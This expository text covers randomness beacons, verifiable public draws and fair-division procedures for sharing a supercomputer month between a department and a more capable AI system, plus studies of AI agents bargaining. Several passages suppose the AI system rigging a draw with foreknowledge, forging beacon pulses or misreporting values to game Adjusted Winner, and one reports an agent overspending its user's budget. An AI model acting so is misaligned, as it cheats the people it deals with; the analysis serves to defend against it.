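In the tosses described so far, the parties make the random number themselves. They could instead agree to use a number that somebody else will publish. According to *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Michael Rabin proposed such a service in 1983 and called it a randomness beacon. In its simplest form, a beacon publishes a signed and timestamped random number at set times. The third party in Rabin's contract-signing protocol, which publishes a number every day, is a beacon.

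Suppose five hospitals also want the month on the supercomputer, so there are now seven claimants. The supercomputer centre wants to use a randomness beacon to draw one of them in a way that anyone can check. Nobody should know the beacon's value early or be able to influence it, and everyone should be able to confirm it afterwards. Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, adds that nobody should be able to block it.

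Three services publish random values free of charge:

| Service | Who runs it | Output | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST beacon | A US government agency | 512 bits a minute | The operator |
| drand | The League of Entropy, a group of organisations | 256 bits every 30 seconds, or every 3 seconds on a newer network | A large enough group of members, or anyone who can break its signatures |
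| CURBy | NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder | 512 bits, about every eight minutes in its first 40 days | The laboratories that run the experiment |

### The NIST beacon

NIST has run a beacon since 2013. Ronald Rivest helped to start the project by pointing out that public random numbers would be useful for auditing voting machines, as NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* recounts. Each message from the beacon is called a pulse, and its main parts are:

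- an index number and a timestamp
- a fresh random value, which the beacon makes by combining the output of at least two hardware generators
- the output of the previous pulse, and of earlier pulses from the same hour, day, month and year
- a commitment to the random value in the next pulse
- NIST's signature

According to *NIST Randomness Beacon Signature Verification*, an independent guide to checking the beacon's pulses, the number people use in a draw is a hash of a pulse's signed contents and its signature.

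Because each pulse contains the output of the one before, the pulses form a hash chain. If NIST altered the pulse from noon last Monday, its output would change and the next pulse would no longer match. To hide this, NIST would have to replace every later pulse too, about 10,000 in a week, and anyone who had saved one of them could expose the change. The links to earlier hours, days, months and years let a user check a year-old pulse against today's without downloading the half a million in between.

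The commitment to the next value lets people combine beacons run by different operators. NIST compares this to Blum's coin toss. Suppose the centre uses NIST's beacon and one in Chile, where a compatible project is under way. At noon both beacons publish commitments, and at 12:01 both reveal their values, which the centre hashes together. Neither operator can change its value after seeing the other's. But an operator that sees the other value first could skip its own pulse and blame a fault. The draft defines such a gap as "presumably due to some kind of outage", and users cannot tell whether it was.

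The chain protects past pulses, but the operator still controls the next one. A dishonest operator that knew the rule for the centre's draw could prepare 20 candidate pulses, each with a valid signature and consistent with the chain, and publish the one it preferred. With seven claimants, the chance that at least one of the 20 favours a chosen claimant is about 95%.

The operator could also calculate pulses long in advance and sell them. To limit this, the format has a field for an outside value that nobody could have known earlier, such as a lottery result. NIST uses the term "promises" for the rules that outsiders cannot check, such as combining several generators properly.

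More computing power would not help the AI system predict the output of a properly working hardware generator, though it might help the system break into the beacon. If the system could break RSA, which NIST uses to sign its pulses, it could forge a pulse and show it to the department. The department could catch the forgery by comparing it with copies of the real pulse that other people had downloaded.

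NIST published the draft in May 2019 and has still not made it final.

### How drand shares a signature

drand removes the single operator. Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL, Kudelski Security, Protocol Labs and the University of Chile founded the League of Entropy, which runs it, according to Cloudflare's *League of Entropy*. The members jointly hold one signing key, and a certain number of them, the threshold, must cooperate to use it.

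This method of sharing a key hides it in a curve that can be reconstructed only from enough points. Suppose the secret is 5 and the threshold is two. The secret is then the starting height of a line that rises by, say, 3 with each step. The line's heights after one, two and three steps are 8, 11 and 14, and each of three members gets one of these numbers as a share. Any two members can draw the line and trace it back to 5. One member alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point can start at any height. A threshold of 11 requires a curve that takes 11 points to determine. The real calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime.

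Whoever drew the line would know the secret. In drand, each member therefore draws its own curve and sends every other member a point on it. Each member's final share is the sum of the points it received, and the secret key is the sum of all the starting heights, which nobody knows. Members can also check the points they receive and expose anyone who sends false ones. After this setup, drand's *Cryptography* describes each round as follows:

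1. Each member signs the round number with its share of the key. In one version of drand, it signs the previous round's signature as well.
2. The members send each other these partial signatures. Anyone can check whether a partial signature is genuine.
3. Anyone who has enough partial signatures to reach the threshold combines them into the group's full signature.
4. A hash of the full signature is the random value. Anyone can check the signature with the group's public key.

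Each message has only one valid signature under the group's key, so the full signature is the same whichever members contribute. Unlike in Ethereum's RANDAO, a member cannot change the result by withholding a signature, because the others can produce the same result without that member.

According to Bonneau, drand had 20 nodes (the computers that hold shares) in March 2025, and 11 of them had to sign. In July 2026 drand's *Join us as a partner!* described the League as 15 independent organisations. The threshold, the number of nodes that must sign, has to be more than half the total, so it would be at least eight if each organisation ran one node. The threshold can change whenever the members issue new shares, so the centre should look up the current one before a draw. It should also check whether any organisation runs several nodes.

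### Members who conspire and outsiders who break the signatures

With 20 nodes and a threshold of 11, cheaters could do the following:

| Cheater | Know values early? | Hold values back? | Change a value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 nodes | No | No | No |
| 10 nodes | Only once the others have signed | Yes | No |
| 11 or more nodes | Yes, all future values | Yes | No |
| An outsider who can break the signatures | Yes, all future values | No | No |

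Ten nodes can hold a value back because the other ten are one signature short. If the honest nodes send out their partial signatures, the ten cheaters can complete the value privately and decide when to release it. drand's *Security Model* explains that an attacker could reach the same position with fewer nodes by knocking others offline. If the centre had promised to use a later round whenever a value was late, the cheaters could reject a result they disliked and get a second chance, like a party that quits a coin toss.

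Someone who knows future values may be able to rig a draw, even though nobody can change the values. Suppose the AI system knows the value for Friday's draw and the centre lets it suggest the wording of the rules. If the wording affects the result, as it does in the procedure NIST recommends, the system can try different wordings until it finds one that makes it win. With seven claimants, this takes seven attempts on average. Bonneau points out that attacks on such beacons are invisible. The values would look the same whether or not somebody already knew them.

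To make this harder, the League regularly gives its members new shares of the same key. A thief who had stolen six shares before the change and five afterwards could not combine them. But a thief who collected 11 shares from the same set could work out the key. New shares would not help then, because the key stays the same, so the League would have to switch to a new key.

The members also rely on the same software. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes a serious flaw that could have exposed the group's key. The developers fixed it within about a day of hearing about it, and nobody is known to have exploited it.

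A party that could break drand's signature scheme could calculate the key from public information, without help from any members. The signatures rely on an elliptic curve, so the recent warning to treat elliptic-curve cryptography as affected by the unpublished new methods may apply to drand. Because drand derives its randomness from the signature, the same breakthrough would do more damage there than to the NIST beacon, which gets its randomness from hardware and uses a signature to prove who published the number.

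If the department and the AI system are the only claimants, they don't need a beacon. A department that suspects the AI system of having a secret method would do better to toss a coin using an unconditionally hiding commitment. A beacon is more useful when there are many claimants or when the public must be able to check the result.

Bonneau and three colleagues proved in 2025 that a group with a dishonest majority can produce fair coin flips only if it uses some kind of delay function. The randomness service drand has no delay function, so it needs most of its nodes to be honest.

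drand was still in regular use in 2026. League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed no downtime in the 90 days to 28 February, and Karma, a website that tracks grants, lists maintenance and new shares for every quarter of the year.

### Random numbers from entangled photons

CURBy, the Colorado University Randomness Beacon, opened in 2025. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantum Entanglement Powers New Publicly Accessible Random Number Generator* calls it the first publicly accessible generator based on quantum entanglement. Entanglement is a connection between particles that makes measurements on them agree in ways that measurements on ordinary objects cannot. CURBy uses a Bell test, which can show that nobody knew the results in advance, however much computing power they had.

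A Bell test works like a game between two measuring stations. In each trial, each station receives a random input, 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1 without access to the other's input. If both inputs are 1, the stations win if their outputs differ. Otherwise, they win if their outputs match.

If their answers are fixed in advance, the stations can win at most three of the four cases, or 75% of trials on average. They win all three cases in which at least one question is 0 only if the first station's answer to 0 equals both of the second station's answers, and its answer to 1 equals the second station's answer to 0. All four answers are then the same, so the stations lose when both questions are 1. Stations that measure entangled photons can win up to about 85% of trials.

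If the stations win clearly more than 75% of the time, their answers were not all fixed in advance, so nobody could have had a complete list of them. Stations with fixed answers would win about 7,500 of 10,000 trials, with a standard deviation of 43, so 8,000 wins would be practically impossible. Unlimited computation would not help the AI system predict the answers, because they did not exist before the measurement.

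In practice some photons get lost, and experiments beat 75% by only a tiny margin. CURBy therefore runs about 250,000 trials a second. Software then condenses millions of results, each only slightly unpredictable, into 512 bits that are almost perfectly random. In 2025 the team reported in *Nature* that the process succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts over the first 40 days. The bits' departure from perfect randomness, multiplied by the probability of success, was at most 2<sup>−64</sup>, or about one in 18 billion billion.

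This guarantee holds only if the equipment cannot predict the questions and the stations cannot signal each other during a trial. Signaling is impossible if the stations are so far apart that light could not travel between them in time. The laboratories must also run the experiment as described and report the results honestly.

Users of a public randomness service have to trust its operators. NIST says that Bell tests assure the people who run the experiment that nobody manipulated the numbers. However, someone who downloads 512 bits from a website cannot tell whether they came from measurements of photons or were made up by a dishonest technician. To address this, CURBy records each step in hash chains that several organisations keep and link together, so that later changes would be visible. Hash chains rely on ordinary cryptography, so only the measurements, not the records, are protected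 against unlimited computing power. NIST has also looked at using quantum computers to produce randomness that outsiders could certify for themselves.

CURBy's users need no quantum equipment, unlike parties to a quantum coin toss. The department would have to trust the laboratories, but it would need to estimate the AI system's computing power only when checking the records.

### How to run a public draw

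A good random number does not make a draw fair if the organiser can decide afterwards how to use it. Brandão (2021), in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, notes that a draw the public can audit needs a precisely specified procedure as well. NIST's advice is to publish a statement *S* before the beacon's value *R* exists, then use Hash(*S* ‖ *R*), the hash of the two joined together, as the seed for the draw. For the supercomputer, the procedure would be:

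1. The centre publishes a statement with the numbered list of claimants, the exact rule for choosing a winner, the beacon and the future pulse it will use. The statement also explains what happens if the pulse is late.
2. The centre makes no more changes to the list or the rule.
3. When the pulse appears, the centre hashes the statement and the pulse's value together and applies the rule.
4. The centre publishes the statement, the signed pulse and the calculation, so that anyone can repeat the draw.

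The Internet Engineering Task Force has a similar written procedure, from 2004, for choosing a committee. It publishes the pool of volunteers and names the sources of random numbers before those numbers are generated.

The statement should give the number of the pulse, because "the next pulse" can be ambiguous. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) tested this in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, using three servers that each registered a statement and then used a drand value. When the statement reached the servers at times spread over one second, they disagreed about which value to use in about a third of trials. When the statement gave the pulse number, they never disagreed in 807 accepted submissions.

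The centre also has to prove that it published the statement before the pulse appeared. In Karamuk and colleagues' system, several independent servers sign receipts showing when a statement was registered. A statement counts only if every required server has signed a receipt for it, so the centre could backdate a statement only if all of them were dishonest.

An organiser could also prepare several statements and show only the one with the result it wanted. If the centre favoured one of the seven claimants and secretly prepared five versions of the list in different orders, the chance that at least one version would select that claimant is 54%, compared with 14% for a single version. Karamuk and colleagues calculated the effect for an audit that inspects 100 of 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. The owner has a 35% chance of escaping detection with one draw and an 88% chance with five secret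 attempts.

Their remedy is to agree on a name for the draw in advance. Each server accepts only one statement under that name, and after the pulse the claimants ask each server directly which statement it holds. This also stops the centre from abandoning a draw and blaming a technical fault. Someone could still run another draw under a different name, so the claimants have to agree that only one name counts.

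### One draw among seven claimants

Suppose the centre numbers the claimants from 0 to 6, with the department as 0, the AI system as 1 and the hospitals as 2 to 6. The winner's number is the remainder when the seed is divided by 7. A real seed might have 256 bits, but this example uses eight, which gives a seed from 0 to 255. If the seed is 200, claimant 4 wins, because 200 = 28 × 7 + 4.

The list has to be final before anyone knows the seed. If the centre could add an eighth claimant afterwards and keep the same seed, dividing 200 by 8 would leave a remainder of 0, and the department would win instead. If the hash includes the list, any change to the list produces a new seed, but a dishonest organiser could still try one change after another until the result suits them.

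Taking a remainder slightly favours some claimants. With seven claimants and an eight-bit seed, there are 256 possible seeds, and 256 = 36 × 7 + 4, so the first four claimants each win with 37 seeds and the other three with 36.

| Claimants | Winning seeds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 37 each | 14.45% |
| 4 to 6 | 36 each | 14.06% |

A fair chance would be 14.29%. The centre could remove the skew by rejecting seeds 252 to 255 and deriving another seed by a rule it had announced beforehand. Karamuk and colleagues use this method, called rejection sampling. With a 256-bit seed, the skew is too small to matter, because two of the seven claimants get just one extra winning seed each, out of about 10<sup>77</sup> possible seeds.

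*Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu, 2026) uses the same remainder rule with 256-bit seeds. In its 10,000 test lotteries with five players each, a standard statistical test found no sign that any player won too often. Such a test cannot detect whether someone knew the results in advance.

### Draws with money at stake

Filecoin, a network that pays people to store data, uses drand to decide who may add each block to its records and collect the reward. In 2026 Filecoin committed $31,000 to drand's upkeep. Its use of drand shows that a beacon run by many organisations can support a system that constantly pays out money. It also makes drand a more attractive target, since anyone who could predict its values could profit from Filecoin as well as from the centre's draw. Filecoin needs drand to produce blocks, so an outage would disrupt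 the whole network.

The Hot Lotto fraud in the United States shows what can happen when players have to trust a machine they cannot check. Eddie Tipton was in charge of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplied several state lotteries with computers for drawing numbers. He added hidden code that made the draws predictable on a few dates each year. On one of those dates, 29 December 2010, a ticket he had bought in Iowa won about $16.5 million.

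The lottery never paid the prize because the people who tried to claim it would not say who had bought the ticket. A shop's security camera had recorded the purchase, and colleagues later recognised Tipton in the video. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to rigging draws in several states and was sentenced to up to 25 years in prison.

Tipton only needed to know the winning numbers before ticket sales closed. A coalition of drand nodes that reached the threshold could cheat a lottery in the same way, by learning the random values early without changing them.

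## Dividing goods with a party that can predict your choices

If the department and the AI system would rather share the month than draw for it, they can use cut-and-choose. One side divides the month into two parts, and the other takes whichever part it prefers. Each side can secure at least half by its own valuation, whatever the other side knows or can compute.

To prove this, suppose the month is worth 100 points to each side, and the value of any part is the sum of the values of its hours. The cutter can divide the month into two parts that are each worth 50 points to it, so it gets 50 whichever part the chooser takes. The two parts also add up to 100 points for the chooser, so at least one is worth 50 or more to it, and it can take that one.

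The proof doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute, but it does assume that the cutter can divide the month finely enough to make equal parts, and that the value of a share is the sum of the values of the days in it. The second assumption would fail for a department whose only job needs three unbroken weeks.

### What an informed cutter can keep

In the earlier example, the two sides valued the days and nights like this:

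| | Days | Nights |
|---|---|---|
| Department | 60 | 40 |
| AI system | 30 | 70 |

Suppose the AI system cuts, and it knows the department's values from years of public computing logs. It puts five-sixths of the days in one part, and the remaining days and all the nights in the other. Each part is worth 50 points to the department, so adding a few minutes to the first part is enough to make the department choose it. The AI system keeps the other part, which is worth 75 points to it.

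Without that knowledge, the AI system's only safe cut is to make both parts worth 50 points to itself. For example, it could put five-sevenths of the nights in one part and everything else in the other. The department would take the second part, which is worth about 71 points to it. By predicting the department's choice, the AI system can therefore get 25 points more and leave the department with 21 fewer, even though the department still gets its half.

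Now suppose the department cuts and the AI system chooses. The department doesn't know the AI system's values, so it makes two parts worth 50 points each to itself. If it happens to make the same cut as before, the AI system takes the nights and a sixth of the days and again gets 75 points. If the department instead puts half the days and half the nights in each part, the AI system gets 50. Knowing the department's values doesn't help the AI system here, because a chooser needs only its own values to compare the two parts.

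When one person cuts and the other chooses, it is better to be the chooser if neither knows the other's preferences. *Better Ways to Cut a Cake* (Brams, Jones and Klamler, 2007) gives the example of a cake that is half vanilla and half chocolate. One person values the vanilla twice as much as the chocolate, and the other likes them equally. The cutter gets a piece worth exactly half the cake to them, while the chooser gets 2/3 if it is the vanilla lover and 5/8 if it is the other person. According to *Two person fair division*, the advantage shifts to the cutter once the cutter knows the chooser's preferences.

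Against an AI system that predicts it perfectly, the department gets about 50 points in either role. Choosing still seems better than cutting, because predictions can be wrong. Suppose the AI system thinks the department values the days at 65 points, when the true figure is 60. It offers ten-thirteenths of the days, expecting to keep 77 points. But that offer is worth only 46 points to the department, which takes the other part and gets 54, leaving the AI system with 23. A cutter that isn't sure of its prediction therefore has to make a more generous offer.

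A chooser could also mislead the cutter about what it wants, as Mossel and Tamuz (2010) point out in *Truthful Fair Division*. If the department could convince the AI system that it valued the days at only 52 points, it would get an offer worth about 58. But it is hard to mislead an opponent that has read the logs.

A cutter who knows the chooser's preferences can sometimes gain without making the chooser worse off. *Truth, justice, and cake cutting* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2013) describes a chooser who wants only the cherry. A cutter who knows this can offer the cherry on a sliver of cake and keep the rest, and the chooser still gets everything it wanted.

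### Learning a chooser's preferences

An AI system that starts with no information can learn the department's values if the two divide the same thing repeatedly. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game of *T* rounds, each with an identical cake. In each round, the cutter makes one cut and the chooser takes the left or the right piece.

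Suppose the department and the AI system share the supercomputer permanently and divide each day separately. The AI system names a time, and the department takes the hours before it or after it. The department's midpoint is the time at which the two parts are worth the same to it. If the department always takes the better part, the AI system can find the midpoint to within a minute in 11 days by halving the range each day. For example, if it names noon and the department takes the morning, the midpoint must be before noon, so it names 6 a.m. the next day. Once it has found the midpoint, it can name a time right next to it each day and keep the part it prefers.

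Brânzei and colleagues measure the cutter's success by its regret, the total value it loses compared with a cutter that knew the chooser's values from the start. Against a chooser that always takes the better piece, the regret grows only in proportion to log *T*.

The chooser can slow this down by sometimes taking the worse piece. When the cut is close to the midpoint, the chooser loses little by doing this and the cutter loses a lot. For example, suppose the two parts are worth 50.5 and 49.5 points to the department, and 30 and 70 to the AI system. If the department takes the part worth 49.5, it loses one point and the AI system loses 40.

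Against such a chooser, the cutter divides the range into six intervals that it values equally, cuts many times at each of the five points between them, and treats the chooser's more frequent choice at each point as the true one. It then narrows the range to the intervals around the place where the choices change, and repeats the process. If the chooser gives up at most about *T*<sup>α</sup> in total, and the cutter knows α, the cutter's regret is about *T*<sup>(1+α)/2</sup>, which is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor.

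*Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (Brânzei and Phillips, 2026) extends the analysis to cutters that make several cuts. A cutter that likes both ends of the cake can offer the middle and keep the ends, so knowing the chooser's values helps the cutter more, but those values take longer to learn. The table shows the cutter's regret over 10,000 rounds, measured in whole cakes and ignoring constants and minor factors.

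| Chooser | One cut | Two cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better part | log *T*, about 13 | *T*<sup>1/2</sup>, or 100 |
| Gives up about 100 cakes in total | *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, or 1,000 | *T*<sup>5/6</sup>, about 2,150 |

By giving up about 1% of the total value, a chooser can make a cutter that makes single cuts lose about 10%. If the cutter may divide the cake in any way, its regret is at least of order *T*/(log *T*)<sup>2</sup>, even against a chooser that always takes the better part.

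The department should also keep its willingness to sacrifice secret, because a cutter that doesn't know α can guarantee only a regret of about *T*/log *T*. At that rate, increasing the number of rounds from 10,000 to 100 million only halves the average loss per round. Any cutter that guarantees a regret of *T*<sup>β</sup>, with β below 1, against such choosers will face some chooser that makes it lose a fixed share in every round. These limits do little to protect the department if the AI system has already learned the department's values from the logs.

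### Holding the other side to half

The chooser can also stop the cutter from gaining much. If the chooser must choose before seeing the cut, it can pick left or right at random, which gives each party exactly half on average. If it sees the cut first, it can use a strategy from Brânzei and colleagues, which divides the cake into √*T* intervals that the chooser values equally. Each time a cut falls in an interval, the chooser takes the opposite side from the one it took the last time a cut fell there.

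Over 10,000 days, the department would use 100 intervals and average at least 49% of the value. If every minute is worth between half and twice the average to both sides, the AI system would get at most 54%. The department needs no information about the AI system and hardly any computing power.

But a department that always takes the better part already gets at least half. Alternating mainly takes value from the AI system without giving it to the department. The threat of alternating is probably more useful, because it could persuade the AI system to offer more than half.

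A cutter can also hold the chooser's share to about half, but the proven limit takes far too many rounds to become useful. If no part of the cake is worth more than twice the average, the limit on the chooser's share falls below 100% only after about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> rounds.

Brânzei and colleagues also study players who move simultaneously and respond as well as they can to the other's past moves. Both players' average payoffs approach half of the total value. After 10,000 rounds, the cutter's average is within about 6 percentage points of half and the chooser's is within about 3.

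### Moving knives and Adjusted Winner

In a moving-knife procedure, a referee slides a knife along the cake, and the first party to call "stop" gets the part the knife has passed. An honest party calls when it values that part at half the cake, which guarantees it at least half.

Suppose the referee moves through the nights first and then the days. An honest AI system calls after five-sevenths of the nights and gets 50 points, while the department gets 71. If the AI system knows when the department will call, it can wait until just before then and take all the nights and almost a sixth of the days. The department then gets 50 points and the AI system gets 75, the same as when an informed AI system cuts. Waiting is risky, though, because the AI system gets only 25 points if the department calls first.

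With three or more parties, lying may carry no risk. *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (Bu, Song and Tao, 2021) gives an example for the standard moving-knife procedure in which a party that misreports its values never does worse than if it had told the truth, and sometimes does better.

Adjusted Winner, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed for two parties, tries to share the gains equally. People have used it in divorce settlements. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, describe the steps:

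1. Each side divides the same number of points among the goods and reports them to a mediator.
2. Each good goes to the side that gave it more points.
3. The side that is ahead hands over goods, or fractions of goods, until both sides have the same number of points. It starts with the good for which the two sides' valuations are closest in ratio.

If both sides are honest, the department first gets the days, worth 60 points, and the AI system gets the nights, worth 70. The AI system then gives the department one-eleventh of the nights, so each side ends up with about 64 points. No other division would make one side better off without making the other worse off, and at most one good has to be split.

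An informed party can manipulate this by almost copying the other side's report. Suppose the AI system reports 59 points for the days and 41 for the nights. It still gets the nights, but it appears to have only 41 points to the department's 60, so the department has to hand over about 16% of the days. By their true values, the AI system ends up with 74.8 points and the department with 50.4.

An honest party still gets at least half, whatever the other side reports. But Aziz and colleagues show that once the other side has copied its values, the honest party can do almost nothing to get more. The procedure also guarantees the copier half, as measured by the values the copier reported. Those are nearly the honest party's own values, so the honest party can get only slightly more than half.

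Brams and colleagues propose a "surplus procedure" in which both sides report their values to a referee. Each side first gets a piece worth half of the cake by its own report. The referee then usually divides the piece between their midpoints so that each side gets the same proportion of that piece's value, again by its own report. In the vanilla and chocolate example, the two people get shares they value at 7/12 and 9/16 of the cake.

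Brams and colleagues prove that nobody can be sure of gaining by lying in this procedure. Chen and colleagues call this kind of truthfulness "strikingly weak". This guarantee is enough for a cautious party that knows nothing about the other side, but an AI system that can predict the department's report may know that a lie will work.

### Making prediction worthless

Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which lying never helps a party, even one that knows everyone else's values. Bu and colleagues proved that, even with only two parties, no procedure without randomness can meet this standard and also guarantee each party half of the cake's value, according to the values it reports. This holds even if the procedure may leave part of the cake unused. A truthful procedure therefore has to use randomness, guarantee less than half, or work only for limited kinds of preferences.

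Chen and colleagues found a procedure that uses no randomness, for parties that value all the hours they want equally and the rest not at all. It gives each hour that only one party wants to that party, divides the hours both want so that the two parties' totals are as equal as possible, and discards the hours neither wants.

Suppose the department alone wants 100 hours, the AI system alone wants 200, and both want another 300. The procedure gives each 300 hours. If the AI system falsely claims another 100 hours that nobody wants, each side gets 350, but the AI system can use only 250 of its hours. The procedure guarantees an honest party at least half of the hours it wants. However, the department cannot say that it values days more than nights.

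Randomness allows for more complicated preferences. Mossel and Tamuz, and independently Chen and colleagues, divide the goods into parts that are worth exactly the same to everyone by their reported values, then assign the parts at random. For the department and the AI system, each part could contain half of the days and half of the nights. An honest party always gets exactly half, and a liar also gets half on average, so predicting the other side gives no advantage.

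An honest department would get its half even if the AI system had rigged the random draw, because both parts are worth 50 points to it. But the department gives up any chance of the 64 points that Adjusted Winner would give two honest parties.

Mossel and Tamuz recover some of this gain with a second procedure. It first draws a division at random, without using the parties' reports. If each party would get more than half the value by its own report, the division stands. Otherwise, the procedure falls back on equal parts.

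Suppose the draw picks one of the four ways to assign the days and the nights without splitting either. One time in four, it gives the days to the department and the nights to the AI system, and both accept. On average, the department gets 52.5 points and the AI system gets 55. A side that lies can only miss a division it would have liked or accept one it would have disliked. The gain is small here because most draws fail, and with many goods a random division might almost never suit both sides.

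The table gives the department's points first and the AI system's second, rounded to the nearest point except for the random proposal. The department is honest throughout. Figures for the random methods are averages.

| Method | AI system honest and uninformed | AI system predicts the department |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose, AI system cuts | 50–71 and 50 | 50 and 75 |
| Cut-and-choose, department cuts | 50 and 50–75 | 50 and 50–75 |
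| Moving knife, nights first | 71 and 50 | 50 and 75 |
| Adjusted Winner | 64 and 64 | 50 and 75 |
| Equal parts at random | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Random proposal with a fallback | 52.5 and 55 | 52.5 and 55 |

If the department cares only about its own points, the random proposal is the best of these methods against an AI system that predicts the department perfectly. If the department thinks the AI system knows little about it, Adjusted Winner offers more points.

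### Goods that cannot be split

If the supercomputer centre won't split the month, the two sides can hold a lottery for it. Neither side reports how much it values the month, so there are no reports to predict, and a public randomness service can supply the random number. But a lottery leaves one side with nothing, and a side that needs the month more has no better chance of getting it.

The risk is much smaller when there are many goods. Suppose the centre offers 720 one-hour slots, and each side rates every slot from 1 to 3. Mossel and Tamuz group the slots with the same pair of ratings, such as a 3 from the department and a 1 from the AI system. They divide each group evenly at random and toss a coin for any slot left over.

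Lying does not change a party's average share in this procedure. An honest party is also certain to get close to an equal share. With *k* parties, *n* goods and ratings up to *M*, the shortfall is at most a fraction *kM*<sup>*k*+1</sup>/*n* of that share. Here that is 54/720, or 7.5% of half, so the department gets at least 46% of the total value. Tossing a coin for every slot would also make lying pointless, but an unlucky department could end up with far less.

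### Finding a good division and checking a share

A stronger computer is more useful for finding the best division than for finding a fair one. A common goal is to maximise the product of the two sides' values, which favours divisions that are good for both. Giving the department the days and the AI system the nights has a product of 60 × 70 = 4,200, compared with about 4,050 for Adjusted Winner. When goods can be split and each side's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the goods in it, computers can efficiently find the division with the highest product.

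When goods cannot be split, finding the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' values is hard in general. Suppose both sides agree on the value of each of 100 goods. The total value is then fixed, so the product is largest when the two bundles are as close to equal in value as possible. Finding out whether an exactly equal split exists is the partition problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> ways to divide the 100 goods. Many cases are much easier, such as those where all the values are small whole numbers.

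The equal parts that make prediction useless can be hard to find. Chen and colleagues knew of no general algorithm for finding them, though they gave one for values that change along straight lines. Mossel and Tamuz warn that their procedures for divisible goods may require infinitely long reports or calculations no computer can carry out.

Fair division can also take a lot of work when there are more parties. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another party's share. In 2016 Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found a method for envy-free division among any number of parties, but their upper bound on the number of questions the parties must answer is a tower of exponents. *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (2026) reduces the average number of questions to a polynomial.

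A weaker party can leave the searching to the stronger one. The AI system can propose a division, and the department can add up the value of its own share and refuse if the total is below 50 points. This check takes almost no computation and does not require trusting the AI system.

But the check doesn't measure how much more the department could have got. A division that gives the department 50 points and the AI system 75 passes, as does one that gives them 64 each. The check also doesn't show whether the division is wasteful. Aziz and colleagues prove that a division is wasteful exactly when each side holds some of a good that the other values relatively more, so testing for waste requires both sides' values. For example, if each side gets half the days and half the nights, both could gain by trading nights for days. The division that an informed AI system would choose leaves no such trade,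 so it would pass both tests.

To test for waste, the department would have to rely on the AI system's account of what the system wants. The department also has to judge correctly what the nights are worth to it. If it used the AI system's forecasts to make that judgment, it could accept a share that turns out to be worth less than half.

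## What happened when stronger and weaker AI agents bargained

The department and the AI system could also haggle over the month without fixed rules. Cut-and-choose guarantees each side half by its own valuation, but open bargaining guarantees a side only what it would have without a deal. If the supercomputer would otherwise stand idle, the department gets nothing without a deal, so even a share worth 10 of its 100 points is better than walking away. How much more it gets may depend on which side bargains better.

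Companies already let AI agents bargain for them. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). Researchers have begun to test what happens when one side has a better agent.

These tests compare stronger and weaker language models, which is not the same as comparing computing power. A stronger model usually takes more computation to train and run, but its makers may also have trained it to be more or less accommodating. Liang and Xu varied computation separately by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reason for less or more time before each move. More reasoning led to quicker agreements but did not noticeably change the split. But both sides reasoned equally hard, so the test does not show what happens when only one side can reason for longer.

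### A market for used goods

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that Anthropic held in December 2025, in which agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of using Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods, so the experiment did not test how to hold an unwilling party to a deal.

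The stronger agents got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each advantage was worth about a fifth of a typical sale. One employee's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Employees also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku.

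If the models were equally good, chance would produce price gaps this large about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. The estimates use only completed deals, however, and Anthropic warns that they may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Much of that $5.55 gap probably comes from differences in what the agents bought, since the comparison of identical items puts the effect of the buyer's model at $2.45.

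An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on whether items sold or on what the agent paid as a buyer. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices.

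The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded with colleagues for small sums, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. The gap was smaller in an earlier study of simulated retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. The larger danger may be that agents ignore their instructions. One agent in that study agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user had hoped to spend $500.

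### Whether people notice a worse deal

The employees in Project Deal gave no sign of noticing which agent had served them better. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Employees were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but chance could easily explain the difference.

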